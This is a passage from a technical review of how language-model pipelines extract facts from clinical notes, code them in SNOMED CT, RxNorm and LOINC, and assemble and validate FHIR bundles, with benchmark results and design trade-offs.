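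KIRI's lead over SNOBERT was not statistically significant. KIRI did better than both other teams on concepts that never appeared in the training notes, scoring 0.270 against their 0.235 and 0.231, probably because it could look up the names in SNOMED CT. But all three scored much higher, between 0.470 and 0.526, on concepts that did appear in those notes. Davidson and colleagues considered none of the systems good enough for clinical decision support.

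The language models in that competition are now old. DrivenData's *SNOMED CT Entity Linking Benchmark* continues the test and accepts new systems. Newer models seem to improve accuracy moderately when they choose from a good list of candidate codes. In Song and colleagues' test, selection by a language model raised accuracy from 82.6% to 86.7%. On a subset of the phrases, Claude Opus 5 reached 88.6%, GPT-5.6-sol 87.7% and two DeepSeek V4 models slightly less, so the choice among strong models made little difference. The test used isolated phrases, so it didn't measure how well the models use the rest of a note.

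The benefit was smaller in Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues' *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents* (2026). Having GPT-4.1 choose among the candidates raised the F1 score for finding and coding facts from 38.6% to 39.7%, but more than tripled the cost per document, from 1.9 to 6.3 US cents. Another model had already re-ranked the candidates by comparing each one with the phrase, which left less for GPT-4.1 to improve.

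A hospital can combine the two methods by keeping a dictionary of its own confirmed mappings and sending only the remaining phrases to a model. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool*, tested a similar arrangement on lists of local terms from Korean hospitals. At two hospital networks, matching against SNOMED CT names alone gave exact matches for about 35% of diagnoses. Adding mappings that other hospitals had confirmed raised this to about 95%. Park and colleagues think shared record software explains why these networks gained so much. At the other two networks, exact matches rose only to 37% and 55%.

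### Why retrieval helped PIGEON more

In PIGEON, the search module takes the name of each extracted diagnosis, procedure or drug, finds the ten nearest codes by embedding, and asks MedGemma 4B, a small language model, to choose one. Eryılmaz and colleagues measured the effect on synthetic letters:

| Type of code | F1 before search | F1 after search |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-10, full code | 0.731 | 0.867 |
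| ICD-10, category only | 0.880 | 0.901 |
| Procedures (OPS) | 0.635 | 0.730 |
| Drugs (ATC) | 0.852 | 0.918 |

For diagnoses, the model usually had the right category already, and the search mostly helped it get the last part of the code right.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate comparison with other models, the same paper reports uncorrected scores of 0.840 for full ICD-10 codes and 0.937 for drug codes. Measured from those scores, the search would have added less than three points for diagnoses and slightly lowered the score for drug codes. The before-and-after pairs in the table are the better measure because Eryılmaz and colleagues present them as a direct test of the module.

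Born and colleagues' results look very different. With retrieval, GPT-5.2 produced no invented SNOMED CT codes, and each of the two Claude models produced only one. But the F1 scores fell sharply, while the competition's character-based score rose:

| Model | F1 without retrieval | F1 with retrieval | Character score without | Character score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.4% | 18.7% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
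| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 22.6% | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 22.1% | 4.8% | 14.1% |

The F1 scores without retrieval are hard to reconcile with another result from the same study. Only 29.8% of GPT-5.2's codes matched the reference when it received every phrase in advance, but its recall was 45.0% and its precision 72.3% when it had to find the phrases itself. The harder task is unlikely to have led to better codes. Born and colleagues discuss recall in this setting as the share of mentions that the models found, so these F1 scores may count a correctly located phrase as a success even if its code is wrong. In that case, the drop in F1 doesn't show that retrieval made the coding worse.

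The character-based score does require the right code. Retrieval raised this score for all three models, but they remained far below KIRI's 50.5% on the same notes. KIRI had the advantage of learning from the revised annotations in the training notes, which the language models never saw, but several features of the search probably also lowered the models' scores.

Born and colleagues' search index included only SNOMED CT's fully specified names, which are long and formal, and left out the synonyms. Many of the phrases they looked up were blood test abbreviations, such as "MCV", which look little like these names. PIGEON searched the official German catalogues and the hospital's own descriptions of its codes. Its synthetic letters came from the same hospital's data, so some phrases may have matched those descriptions almost word for word.

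Born and colleagues gave their models five candidate codes per phrase, and PIGEON used ten. The number of candidates probably matters less than the index. Song and colleagues' accuracy was 83.5% with one candidate and between 87.5% and 88.0% with three or more, and 20 candidates were no better than three. A short list is enough when the search is good, but a model can't choose the right code if it isn't on the list.

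PIGEON's search module starts from a diagnosis that the model has already extracted and named, and the scoring compares sets of codes. In Born and colleagues' test, the models first had to find thousands of phrases in real notes, and the character-based score also depends on where each phrase begins and ends. The reference annotations came largely from the company's own system, so a reasonable code could count as wrong.

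If no candidate scores at least 0.9, PIGEON keeps the code that the main model wrote. That model was trained on tens of thousands of letters containing such codes, so the codes it writes are often right. Born and colleagues' models could only choose a candidate or answer that none was suitable.

PIGEON's rule improves its score but can accept an invented code. A hospital that adopts the rule should check the original code with a terminology server and mark that code for review.

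Park and colleagues' results support the idea that the embedding model wasn't the main problem. They used text-embedding-3-small, as Born and colleagues did, but they included SNOMED CT synonyms, expanded abbreviations by hand and filtered the results by concept type. Even without mappings from other hospitals, the right concept was among the top five for 85.5–88.9% of diagnoses. Their input was lists of diagnosis terms, which are easier than phrases from notes. A hospital should still measure how often its own search puts the right concept among the top five before trying a more expensive language model, because that share limits how many codes any model choosing from those five can get right.

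### Drugs

Drug names suit retrieve-and-select because most of them can be reduced to a short list of ingredients. *RxMap* (Korpela, Rubin et al., 2026) describes a tool that maps drug names to RxNorm ingredients in two ways and compares the results. RxNorm's approximate search finds the closest entry, and a language model separately reads the text and lists the active ingredients.

The tool gives the mapping high confidence if the two lists are identical, and moderate confidence if they match only after it standardises the names, as with "acetylsalicylic acid" and "aspirin". Otherwise, it looks for RxNorm entries that cover the model's list, starting with the largest combinations, and marks the result as low confidence.

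On 22,624 drug names from an American health survey, RxNorm's search alone had an F1 score of 0.859. Adding GPT-5-nano raised it to 0.906, and adding Gemini 2.0 Flash raised it to 0.966. The models helped most with misspellings such as "BENZONATE", cut-off names such as "SULFAMET", and brand names. With Gemini, each name took about 3.7 seconds and cost $0.0002. The tool stores its answers so it doesn't process the same name twice.

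Agreement between the two methods is a useful signal, but they aren't fully independent. The language model sees the search result before it answers, although it is told to ignore that result if it conflicts with the original text. A wrong result could therefore influence the model and produce false agreement.

The reference answers may contain mistakes too. One published example maps "DIPHEN-ATROP" to diphenhydramine, an antihistamine, and atropine, but the abbreviation almost certainly stands for diphenoxylate and atropine, a common combination for diarrhoea. Errors like this are dangerous because they leave a valid code in the record for a drug the patient never took.

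For "Metformin 500 mg bd", RxMap would return only the ingredient, metformin. That is enough to check for interactions or find patients who have taken the drug, and the strength and frequency can go in the dosage fields. The other errors that Korpela and colleagues found mostly involved chemical detail, such as returning the wrong salt of a drug, or "vitamin D" for cholecalciferol.

ATC codes, which the Essen hospital uses, add a different problem because they also depend on what a drug is for. Aspirin has one code as a painkiller and another as a drug that prevents blood clots, so a note that gives only the name "aspirin" isn't enough to choose between them.

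### Laboratory tests

*Synthetic Hospital* maps laboratory findings to LOINC without a language model. Its software removes values, units and words such as "elevated" and "serum", then searches LOINC's names for the remaining text. It found a code for only 1,009 of 3,488 findings, or 28.9%.

Most of the other 71% of entries are interpretations such as "anion-gap metabolic acidosis", which a doctor concludes from several results. LOINC identifies tests, so these interpretations belong in SNOMED CT, and the low figure doesn't mean that the search failed. A converter should separate measurements from interpretations before it searches, or it may attach a LOINC code for one test to a diagnosis that depends on several.

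If several LOINC codes match, the software prefers tests on serum or plasma, tests with a numerical result, and the most established code. These defaults are reasonable for fictional patients, but in a real record they would add details that the doctor never wrote. For "Hb 9.8", the preference for serum or plasma could make the software choose the wrong test, because laboratories normally measure haemoglobin in whole blood.

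A better search can't supply details about a laboratory test that are missing from the note. If the converter can't link to the original laboratory result, it should include the unit and specimen in its search, and leave the test uncoded when the remaining candidate codes differ in a detail the note doesn't mention.

### Procedures

Procedures are harder to code than diagnoses, both in SNOMED CT and in the German catalogue that PIGEON uses. In Park and colleagues' test without shared mappings, the first search result was right for 59.7–66.6% of surgical procedures, compared with 67.9–73.4% of diagnoses.

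A search for "hip replacement" alone will return several codes that fit equally well, because the phrase doesn't give the side, the type of implant or whether the surgeon replaced the whole joint. The converter should collect these details from the rest of the note and include them in the search. If the note doesn't give them, a general procedure code is better than a guess at a detailed one.

When no single SNOMED CT concept covers the whole procedure, SNOMED CT allows postcoordination, which combines several concepts into one expression, such as an operation with a body part and a side. Park and colleagues found that surgical terms often needed this. But the receiving system must be able to interpret such expressions, and many hospitals may find it simpler to send a general code and keep the details as text.

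### Inexact and missing matches

Some SNOMED CT concepts overlap so much that even people can't choose between them consistently. In the competition notes, the annotators linked "stable" and a few similar phrases to "Patient's condition stable" 206 times and to "Symptom not changed" 20 times. All three winning systems scored zero on the second concept. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have chosen inconsistently in some of these cases, which would mean a system could not have determined the expected answer from the text.

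Experts also disagree on other material. In *Jackalope Plus Adventures*, Kaduk, Talapova and colleagues had three experts map 749 terms to the standard concepts of OMOP research databases. The experts matched the reference answers exactly for 54% to 68% of the terms. An automated tool matched them exactly for only 13%, but its answers included at least one of the reference concepts for another 63%. Some of the disagreement was over whether to choose a general concept or a more specific one below it.

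In a patient's record, a concept that is slightly too broad is usually safer than one that is too narrow, because it loses detail but remains true. A concept that is too narrow adds a fact that isn't in the note. If a doctor writes "pneumonia" and the converter selects "viral pneumonia", another doctor may see no reason to give antibiotics.

Some systems use the SNOMED CT hierarchy to reduce these mistakes or to score them more fairly. When Tangchitnob and colleagues also accepted closely related concepts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score rose from 44.7% to 54.6%. Song and colleagues' system, which works with the Human Phenotype Ontology, adds a step when the search and the language model select different but closely related terms. The system shows the model how the terms are related and prompts it to choose again. For "homocysteine that were persistently elevated", this changed the answer from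 an abnormal homocysteine level to a raised one. The step improved overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so it can't make up for a weak search.

A broad concept can also be too vague to be useful. SNOMED CT had no concept for lingzhi, a medicinal mushroom, so models in the Thai study mapped it to "Mushroom". They mapped "croup score", which measures how severe a child's croup is, to "Assessment scale". Both codes are true in a sense, but they give software almost no information about the patient, so such facts are better left as text.

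A search index can lack the right concept even when the code system contains it. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (Noori, 2026) used an index built only from concepts in the competition's training notes, and it lacked the right answer for 9.7% of the cases in the test notes. A hospital that relies on its own past mappings should therefore also search the full code system.

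The selection step also needs a "no match" option. Park and colleagues' tool always suggests a concept, although experts had decided that 1.7% of the surgical terms at one hospital network had no valid match. Some of those terms named only a body part or a material, not a procedure. A hurried reviewer shown five plausible suggestions might pick the closest one even if none is correct.

A converter should leave a fact uncoded if every candidate adds information that isn't in the note, if the only accurate concept is too vague to use, or if the remaining candidates differ in a way that matters and the note doesn't have enough detail to choose between them. The field then holds only the doctor's words, and the hospital can collect the uncoded phrases and review the common ones. If the concept exists under another name, adding the local phrase to the dictionary lets the converter find it for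 every later note. If it doesn't exist, the hospital can request a new concept or create one in its own extension, as Park and colleagues did, but other hospitals will need that extension to look up the code.

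## Assembling and validating the FHIR output

By now the converter has a list of facts from the note, each with its context attributes, a source quotation, and a code if the search found one. Assembling these into a Bundle is mostly routine because FHIR fixes the field names and many of the permitted values, but the Bundle can pass validation and still contain false information.

There are four common ways to build the output. They differ mainly in how much of the FHIR the language model writes.

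| Design | What the model writes | What prevents malformed output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Short answers in a simple form | Ordinary code writes the FHIR | Facts that fit no template get lost |
| Direct generation | The complete FHIR JSON | Nothing | Wrong field names and values |
| Constrained generation | The complete JSON, from permitted pieces only | Software blocks any piece that would break the schema | The rules can force a false value |
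| Agent | Searches and program code | Tools report errors and the model tries again | Higher cost and less predictable runs |

### Templates

With a template, the model never writes FHIR. It fills in a short form, and ordinary code copies the answers into the right fields. For a diagnosis, the code could follow these rules:

| What extraction found | What the code writes |
|---|---|
| A current diagnosis | Condition; `clinicalStatus`: active; `verificationStatus`: confirmed |
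| A suspected diagnosis | Condition; `verificationStatus`: unconfirmed |
| An excluded diagnosis | Condition; `verificationStatus`: refuted; no `clinicalStatus` |
| A relative's diagnosis | FamilyMemberHistory |

If extraction marks the embolism in "?PE, CTPA neg" as excluded, the code records it as refuted every time.

In *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline*, Kirchsteiger, Heiler and colleagues (2026) used this design for the printed leaflets that come with medicines in Austria. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered fixed questions about each leaflet, such as what to do after a missed dose. Code then put the answers into templates, and a server validated each resource separately. The software sent the valid resources to the server as a single transaction, so the server would store all of them or none.

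In a test on ten leaflets, every answer that needed a particular format was formatted correctly, and 20 of the 36 fields were right every time. But precautions scored only 0.20, interactions 0.30 and side effects 0.40, mostly because the model grouped information wrongly or left some out.

PIGEON's intermediate JSON files partly follow the same idea, since software can later turn them into FHIR resources. Eryılmaz and colleagues found that 99.6% of the files for the synthetic letters were valid. The general-purpose Qwen3-235B did slightly better, at 99.9%, but its F1 score for full ICD-10 codes was only 0.50, against 0.84 for PIGEON. A high rate of valid output is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

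The main drawback of templates is that someone has to write and maintain them. A drug template without a field for the reason for stopping would lose "(AKI)" from the metformin line, and the output would still look complete.

### Direct generation, from FHIR-GPT to FHIR Workbench

The simplest design is to ask a model for the finished JSON. An early example is FHIR-GPT, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Enhancing Health Data Interoperability with Large Language Models*. It used GPT-4 to convert 3,671 pieces of text from discharge summaries into one MedicationStatement each, with five separate prompts for the drug, route, schedule, dose and reason. Each prompt contained a FHIR template, four or five examples and a list of permitted codes.

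Less than 0.3% of the output was unreadable as JSON. The share of elements that matched the human annotation exactly ranged from 90.2% for the reason to 98.0% for the amount of drug. GPT-4 could also do simple arithmetic, such as working out that 30 tablets taken three times a day last ten days. (That holds only if the patient takes one tablet each time.)

These were very good results for 2023, but the task was narrow. Human annotators had already located the drug information, and the model didn't have to code drug names or reasons because the full code lists would not fit in the prompt. Li and colleagues also warned that models may invent a code when they can't find a close match.

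Results were much worse when researchers asked for everything at once. Idrissi-Yaghir, Arzideh and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Diverse Test Suite to Assess Large Language Models*, introduced FHIR Workbench, a set of four tests. In one of them, models received 150 synthetic patient notes and had to write a complete Bundle for each, without examples or tools. All 16 models scored below 0.40:

| Model | F1 for converting notes |
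|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 0.363 |
| GPT-4o | 0.347 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.343 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.340 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.208 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.038 |

GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.999 on another of the tests, naming the type of a given resource, so recognising FHIR is evidently much easier than writing it.

The scoring software broke each Bundle into pairs of a field and a value, such as `Observation.valueQuantity.value` and 120, and counted how many pairs matched the reference. A score of 0.36 therefore doesn't mean that 36% of the facts were right. A correct record could lose points for using an equivalent encoding, such as one code instead of two for the broken left hand. GPT-4o had also written the notes from the reference resources, so no model could recover any details it left out.

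The researchers' software corrected common formatting errors, such as stray commas, before scoring, so those errors can't explain the low scores. The 8,192-token output limit may have cut off some long Bundles. All of these models now have successors, so the results are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of what current models can do.

### Constrained generation

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Constrained generation filters the tokens before each pick. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that a separate program checks which tokens could come next without breaking a set of rules, then sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the rules describe valid JSON with certain fields, the model cannot misspell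 a field name or add a stray comma, but it can still reach its output limit before it closes the last bracket.

The filter checks only form. In R4, `clinicalStatus` can only be active, recurrence, relapse, inactive, remission or resolved. Suppose a model has interpreted "?PE, CTPA neg" correctly but is about to record its conclusion in this field. The probabilities below are invented, and the example treats each value as a single token.

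| Next value | Probability before | Permitted | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruled-out | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| resolved | 0.25 | Yes | 0.625 |
| active | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 |
| inactive | 0.05 | Yes | 0.125 |

The software divides each remaining probability by their total, 0.40, so that they sum to 1 again. The most likely result is now "resolved", which means the woman had an embolism and recovered. The filter has replaced a medically correct answer that FHIR doesn't allow with a valid code that is false. A better schema would make `clinicalStatus` optional and put `verificationStatus`, which allows "refuted", before it.

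Models can also fail to produce valid output when the schema is large. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 documents such as financial reports and CVs. When the schema was only in the prompt, 51% of the outputs were valid, compared with 37% when the models used their providers' constrained output modes. All three providers' systems rejected the 31-field schema for CVs, and neither approach produced any valid output for a 369-field schema for financial reports.

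Where a system accepted the schema, the effect on accuracy was mixed. GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.2's score on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. None of the documents were clinical, and the companies may have raised their limits since February 2026, but FHIR looks difficult for these systems. Its full schema is very large, and it is recursive because extensions can contain other extensions. Anthropic's constrained mode did not accept recursive schemas at the time. A hospital would do better to write a small schema for the facts it wants and use templates for the rest.

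When a model reasons before it answers, the JSON schema should constrain only the final answer. Han and colleagues found that applying a schema to the entire response, including the reasoning, sharply reduced the scores of two such models. One of them, LLM-jp-4-32B, got no items right.

### What a validator checks

Whichever design a hospital chooses, it should run the result through a validator. FHIR servers offer this as an operation called `$validate`. According to the definition on Simplifier, a registry of FHIR specifications, the operation returns an OperationOutcome, a resource that lists any problems. For the ruled-out embolism, the reply might look like this:

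```json
{
  "resourceType": "OperationOutcome",
  "issue": [{
    "severity": "error",
    "code": "code-invalid",
    "diagnostics": "'ruled-out' is not in the required value set",
    "expression": ["Condition.clinicalStatus"]
  }]
}
```

HAPI FHIR's *Validation Introduction*, the guide to a widely used open-source library, describes three kinds of validation: a quick check while the software reads the file, an older check against schema files, and a full check against FHIR's formal definitions, which can also include a country's profiles. The full check suits language models best because, according to the guide, its error messages are far more helpful than those of the older method.

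Here is how different checks would apply to the example note:

| Check | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| JSON syntax | A missing bracket |
| Structure | A Condition with no `subject` |
| Value sets | A `clinicalStatus` of "ruled-out" |
| Rules across fields | A haemoglobin value of 9.8 together with a reason why the value is missing |
| Profile | A haemoglobin with no unit, if the profile requires one |
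| References | A link to a Patient that the server doesn't hold |

A resource can pass the basic checks and still not be ready for use. In *Development of a FHIR-based Korean IPS Data Pipeline and User-Centered UI Design*, the AI-generated JSON followed the base R4 syntax without errors, but people still had to replace a Korean code with a SNOMED CT code and fill in mandatory fields, such as the date of a procedure, to meet the rules of the International Patient Summary.

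A hospital can also add its own rules. The *fhir validation* documentation for Inferno, a FHIR testing framework unrelated to *Infherno*, shows how to add extra checks to the standard ones. One useful rule would require the finished Condition to have the status "refuted" if extraction marked the diagnosis as excluded.

### Repair loops

A repair loop sends the validator's errors back to the model. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, sets out the procedure:

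1. The model writes an answer.
2. The validator checks it and lists every field that breaks a rule.
3. If there are no errors, the software accepts the answer.
4. Otherwise, the model receives the original text, its own answer, the errors and the rules, and writes a corrected version.
5. The software repeats the check, allows up to three repairs, and then records a failure. Shen proposes passing these cases to a person.

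Shen tested three small open models from 2024 on 320 invented patient scenarios. The models had to fill in a form with FHIR-based fields and codes for diagnoses and procedures.

| Model | Valid at first | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 95.6% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.4% | 97.5% | 99.1% |

A third repair attempt fixed nothing more. Most answers passed on the first attempt, so the loop needed an average of only 1.11 to 1.20 model calls per scenario.

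Of the 106 answers that failed at first, 102 had a value outside the permitted list or in the wrong format. A typical error was "BD" for twice a day, where the form accepted only the American "BID". The metformin line in the example note also uses "BD", which a model can safely change to "BID" because both mean the same thing.

Other repairs are riskier. One of the answers that still failed after three repairs had the unit mg/kg/hour, which was not on the form's list. Every permitted unit would have been wrong, so it was better for the answer to fail. The form also had fields stating that someone had checked for allergies and drug interactions, and the validator accepted only "true". A model that correctly entered "false" would get an error message, and could clear it by switching to "true" without checking anything. Shen measured only whether the answers followed the form's rules, and says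 that this doesn't imply clinical correctness. The validator also checked only the format of codes, so an invented code in the right format would have passed.

*LLM FHIR Eval*, a benchmark from the health data company Flexpa, tested the approach on FHIR itself. Models converted 14 notes, first with a plain instruction and then with several examples and up to ten calls to `$validate`. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, went from 7 successful conversions to 14, and GPT-4.1 went from 6 to 11. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo got slightly worse, so a model has to be good enough to use the error messages. For Claude Sonnet 4, the cost rose about sixfold and the time more than tripled. Flexpa added the examples and the validator together, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much each helped.

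Validators can also be wrong. *BabelFSH*, a toolkit for producing FHIR terminology resources, treats errors from HL7's validation software as advice because many of them are false alarms. A person can ignore a false alarm, but a model told to remove every error may delete or replace correct information. For example, if the server rejects a genuine code from another country's edition of SNOMED CT, the model may replace it with something less accurate.

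### A valid record of an embolism that never happened

Suppose a model writes "ruled-out" as the `clinicalStatus` of the embolism, gets the error message above, and picks the closest permitted value. The result could be this resource, with placeholders for the formal identifiers of the two code systems:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Condition",
  "clinicalStatus": {
    "coding": [{
      "system": "(identifier of FHIR's clinical status codes)",
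      "code": "resolved"
    }]
  },
  "code": {
    "coding": [{
      "system": "(identifier of SNOMED CT)",
      "code": "59282003",
      "display": "Pulmonary embolism"
    }],
    "text": "?PE, CTPA neg"
  },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/example" },
  "recordedDate": "2026-06-10"
}
```

With the real identifiers in place, this resource passes base R4 validation because the code exists and matches its label, the status is on the permitted list, and `verificationStatus` is optional. But its coded fields indicate that the woman once had a pulmonary embolism. That could matter years later, because doctors count an earlier clot as a risk factor when they suspect a new one. A careful reader might notice that the doctor's own words in the `text` field contradict the code, but software that searches by code would not.

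The model's first attempt was invalid but more accurate than the repaired version. The repair loop removed the only visible sign of a problem, so the software should keep every version and compare them. If a repair changes only a format, as with "BD" and "BID", the software can accept it. If it changes a status, a code, a number or a date, a person should review it, or the software should at least compare the new value with the source quotation.

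Mandatory fields also encourage a model to invent values. If a profile requires a complete stop date for metformin and the note gives only "3/5", the easiest way to satisfy the validator is to make up the rest. FHIR has a standard extension for marking a required value as unknown, and the repair prompt should tell the model to use it where the profile allows. Local rules need the same caution. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* gives the example of a rule that every malignant diagnosis must have a treatment plan. Alerting a clinician to a missing plan could reveal a gap in the record, but a model told to satisfy the rule may invent one.

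### *Infherno*, an agent with tools

In *Infherno*, the model chooses what to do next. Its prompt contains the document, the resource types to produce, the value sets it can search, some sample code and instructions. In each round, the model writes out its reasoning and a piece of Python code. The software runs the code and shows the model the result. For the metformin line, a run might go like this:

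1. The model searches the terminology server for "metformin" and receives a list of SNOMED CT concepts.
2. It writes code that creates a MedicationStatement with the chosen concept, the dosage and the status "stopped".
3. The code puts "500 mg" in a field called `strength`. A MedicationStatement has no such field, so the programming library reports an error.
4. The model moves the amount to `dosage` and runs the code again.
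5. It adds the finished resource to a Bundle and returns this as JSON.

Frei and colleagues also tried constrained generation but decided against it. They argue that a complete grammar for FHIR would be very hard to write, that the constraints may make the content worse, and that the converter would still need a way to search for codes. An agent can also check whether the resources in a Bundle are consistent with one another, which a grammar can't do. The arguments are reasonable, but the paper gives no scores for the grammar-based version.

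Their first test compared six models on ten real American hospital documents and ten synthetic German discharge letters. ChatGPT had written the German letters, and the team edited them by hand. The test scored only which medications each model found. These are the results for the real documents:

| Model | Found | Missed | Recall | Relaxed recall | Entries with a correct code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
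| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 101 | 66 | 0.605 | 0.944 | 104 of 104 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 82 | 85 | 0.491 | 0.766 | 82 of 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78 | 91 | 0.462 | 0.716 | 78 of 79 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76 | 92 | 0.452 | 0.704 | 76 of 77 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 100 | 0.405 | 0.630 | 42 of 69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 134 | 0.193 | 0.302 | 35 of 36 |

Every medication that the models listed was in the reference answers, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about four in ten of the reference medications.

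Relaxed scoring makes the results look much better because it ignores reference entries that all six models missed. This lowers the number of missed drugs by 60 for every model, out of about 167 drugs in total. Some of those entries were debatable, such as drugs outside the discharge list, but ignoring them would also hide any real weakness the models share. The relaxed score of 0.944 may be fairer for a hospital that wants only the discharge medication, but one that wants every drug the patient took should expect something closer to 0.605.

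Six of GPT-5's 69 entries had no code and 21 had a wrong one, although it had the same search tool as the other models. Hospitals can't assume that a model with access to a terminology server will use it properly, so they should check the final codes separately.

The synthetic letters were far easier than the real documents. Qwen3-8B found 15 of 16 medications in the synthetic letters, as many as GPT-5, but fewer than a fifth of those in the real documents. The real documents were almost seven times as long on average, and their drug information was more ambiguous. As with PIGEON, scores on synthetic letters predicted performance on real ones poorly.

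### *Infherno* and a human annotator

In a second test, Frei and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's output for the ten synthetic letters with one person's manual annotation, checking individual items such as a date of birth or a diagnosis code. The model's version was better for 86 items and worse for 46, and neither was clearly better for the other 314.

Of the 86 items on which the model did better, 80 were details that the annotator had left out, such as an address, and most of these were of secondary importance. In the other six, the model and the annotator gave different values. In one letter, for instance, the annotator had coded vomiting as nausea. Among its failures, the model invented a category for a Condition and wrote a body site as German text without a code.

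The result mainly suggests that a program, which doesn't tire, fills in more fields than a person doing repetitive work. That is useful, but more fields aren't always better. Frei and colleagues credit the model with calculating a date of onset by subtracting six weeks from the date of the visit. But a patient who says "six weeks ago" rarely means an exact day, so the record is now more precise than the letter. Recording only the year and month would have been safer.

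The comparison was also small and used a single annotator and clear synthetic letters, so it doesn't show that the model would match a trained coder on real notes.

### Fixed stages in *MedCase-Structured*

Bui Muti, Dulout and Fu (2026), in *MedCase-Structured*, also combined a language model with code checks and a validator, but their software decided the order of the steps. They converted published case reports into FHIR to create a dataset for testing how well models diagnose from structured records. The conversion used Claude Sonnet 4 and had four main stages:

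1. The model extracts the facts, with a verbatim quotation and proposed codes.
2. Software checks the codes against a collection of medical terminologies and accepts, replaces or rejects each one.
3. The model writes the FHIR resources, and has up to three attempts to repair any errors that the validator finds.
4. Ordinary code adds missing resources and standardises units, dates and statuses.

A further step can hide the diagnosis, so that the record doesn't give away the answer.

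The team started with 14,489 cases but excluded 12,783 because they mentioned imaging, which the software couldn't handle. (The example note would have been excluded too, because of its CT scan.) The software converted 1,408 of the remaining 1,706 cases, or 82.5%, into Bundles that passed the checks. Some of these Bundles could still misstate the case.

Most failures involved codes. In the table below, the first six rows count individual codes, and one case could have several. The last three rows count whole cases.

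| Failure | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented LOINC code | 183 | "septic workup" |
| Invented RxNorm code | 126 | An invalid code from the first stage that came back later |
| Drug class instead of a drug | 103 | "oral antibiotics" |
| SNOMED CT code of the wrong type | 33 | A procedure code for a finding |
| Description too specific | 32 | "loosening of lower teeth requiring dental implants" |
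| Vaccine name not recognised | 12 | "Moderna booster" |
| Animal patient | 25 | A veterinary report |
| Several patients in one case | 9 | |
| No age in the text | 4 | |

In the RxNorm example, the software checked the codes before the model wrote the FHIR, so the model could then write an invalid code again. To prevent this, software should insert the approved codes after the model has finished, or the model should write only a label for each fact, which software then replaces with the code. In either case, the terminology check has to cover the final Bundle.

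Many of the other failures were facts that didn't need a code. "Oral antibiotics" doesn't name a drug, and "septic workup" refers to a group of tests. Rejecting these cases made sense because the team wanted a dataset with complete codes. A hospital could instead keep the doctor's words as text and convert the rest of the note, and would probably lose far fewer records.

### Choosing a design

Frei and colleagues argue that fixed stages are too rigid for complicated notes, while Bui Muti and colleagues chose them for a task that needed consistent output. Neither team compared fixed stages with an agent on the same documents, so it isn't clear which is more accurate. Fixed stages are easier to debug because a person can inspect the result of each stage, and a mistake in a later stage can't change an earlier result. An agent can look up something unexpected, but it may process the same note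 differently from one run to the next.

For facts that occur in almost every note, such as diagnoses, drugs and allergies, the safest approach is probably to have the model fill in a small constrained form and use a template to turn the form into FHIR. The model then never has to write a field name or copy a code, and the rule that turns "excluded" into "refuted" is the same for every patient. Facts that don't fit the form can go to an agent, or stay as text until there are enough of them to justify a new template.

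## Testing accuracy and weighing errors

A validator can't check whether a Bundle's contents are true, and published scores may not apply to local notes, so a hospital has to test a converter itself. The test requires a reference standard, which is a set of answers that people have agreed on in advance.

### Building a reference standard

A workable procedure is:

1. Draw notes at random from the departments and note types that the converter will handle, and add extra notes with rare but dangerous facts, such as drug allergies.
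2. Write a guideline on which facts count, which FHIR pattern to use and which alternatives are acceptable.
3. Set aside about 20 notes for practising with the guideline and adjusting the prompt, and never score the converter on them.
4. Have two people annotate every other note independently, without seeing the converter's output.
5. Have an experienced clinician settle the disagreements, and add each decision to the guideline.

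Annotators who see the converter's output first may overlook the same facts it missed. Teams can also easily skimp on settling disagreements between annotators. In *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT* (2020), two medical students annotated one hospital's notes and an experienced clinician settled their disagreements. For another hospital, the team discarded the disputed items. Discarding them is quicker, but it probably removes the hardest cases and makes the software look better than it is.

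The six annotators for the SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge could not agree on all the rules before they started, because each new note raised new questions. According to Davidson and colleagues, they therefore all annotated one shared note each week and discussed the results. Towards the end, they re-annotated some notes that contained disputed concepts and settled the remaining disagreements by a best-of-three vote. The team annotated 272 notes in four weeks, or roughly 11 notes per person per week. A hospital that needs only drugs, allergies and main diagnoses should be able to go faster.

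Clinical experts interviewed for *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) said this kind of labelling takes a lot of time and resources. Hospitals can instead reuse data they already hold, such as registry entries, but these contain errors too. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine values in the test data were wrong, so a perfect converter scored against those values would get only about 92.5%.

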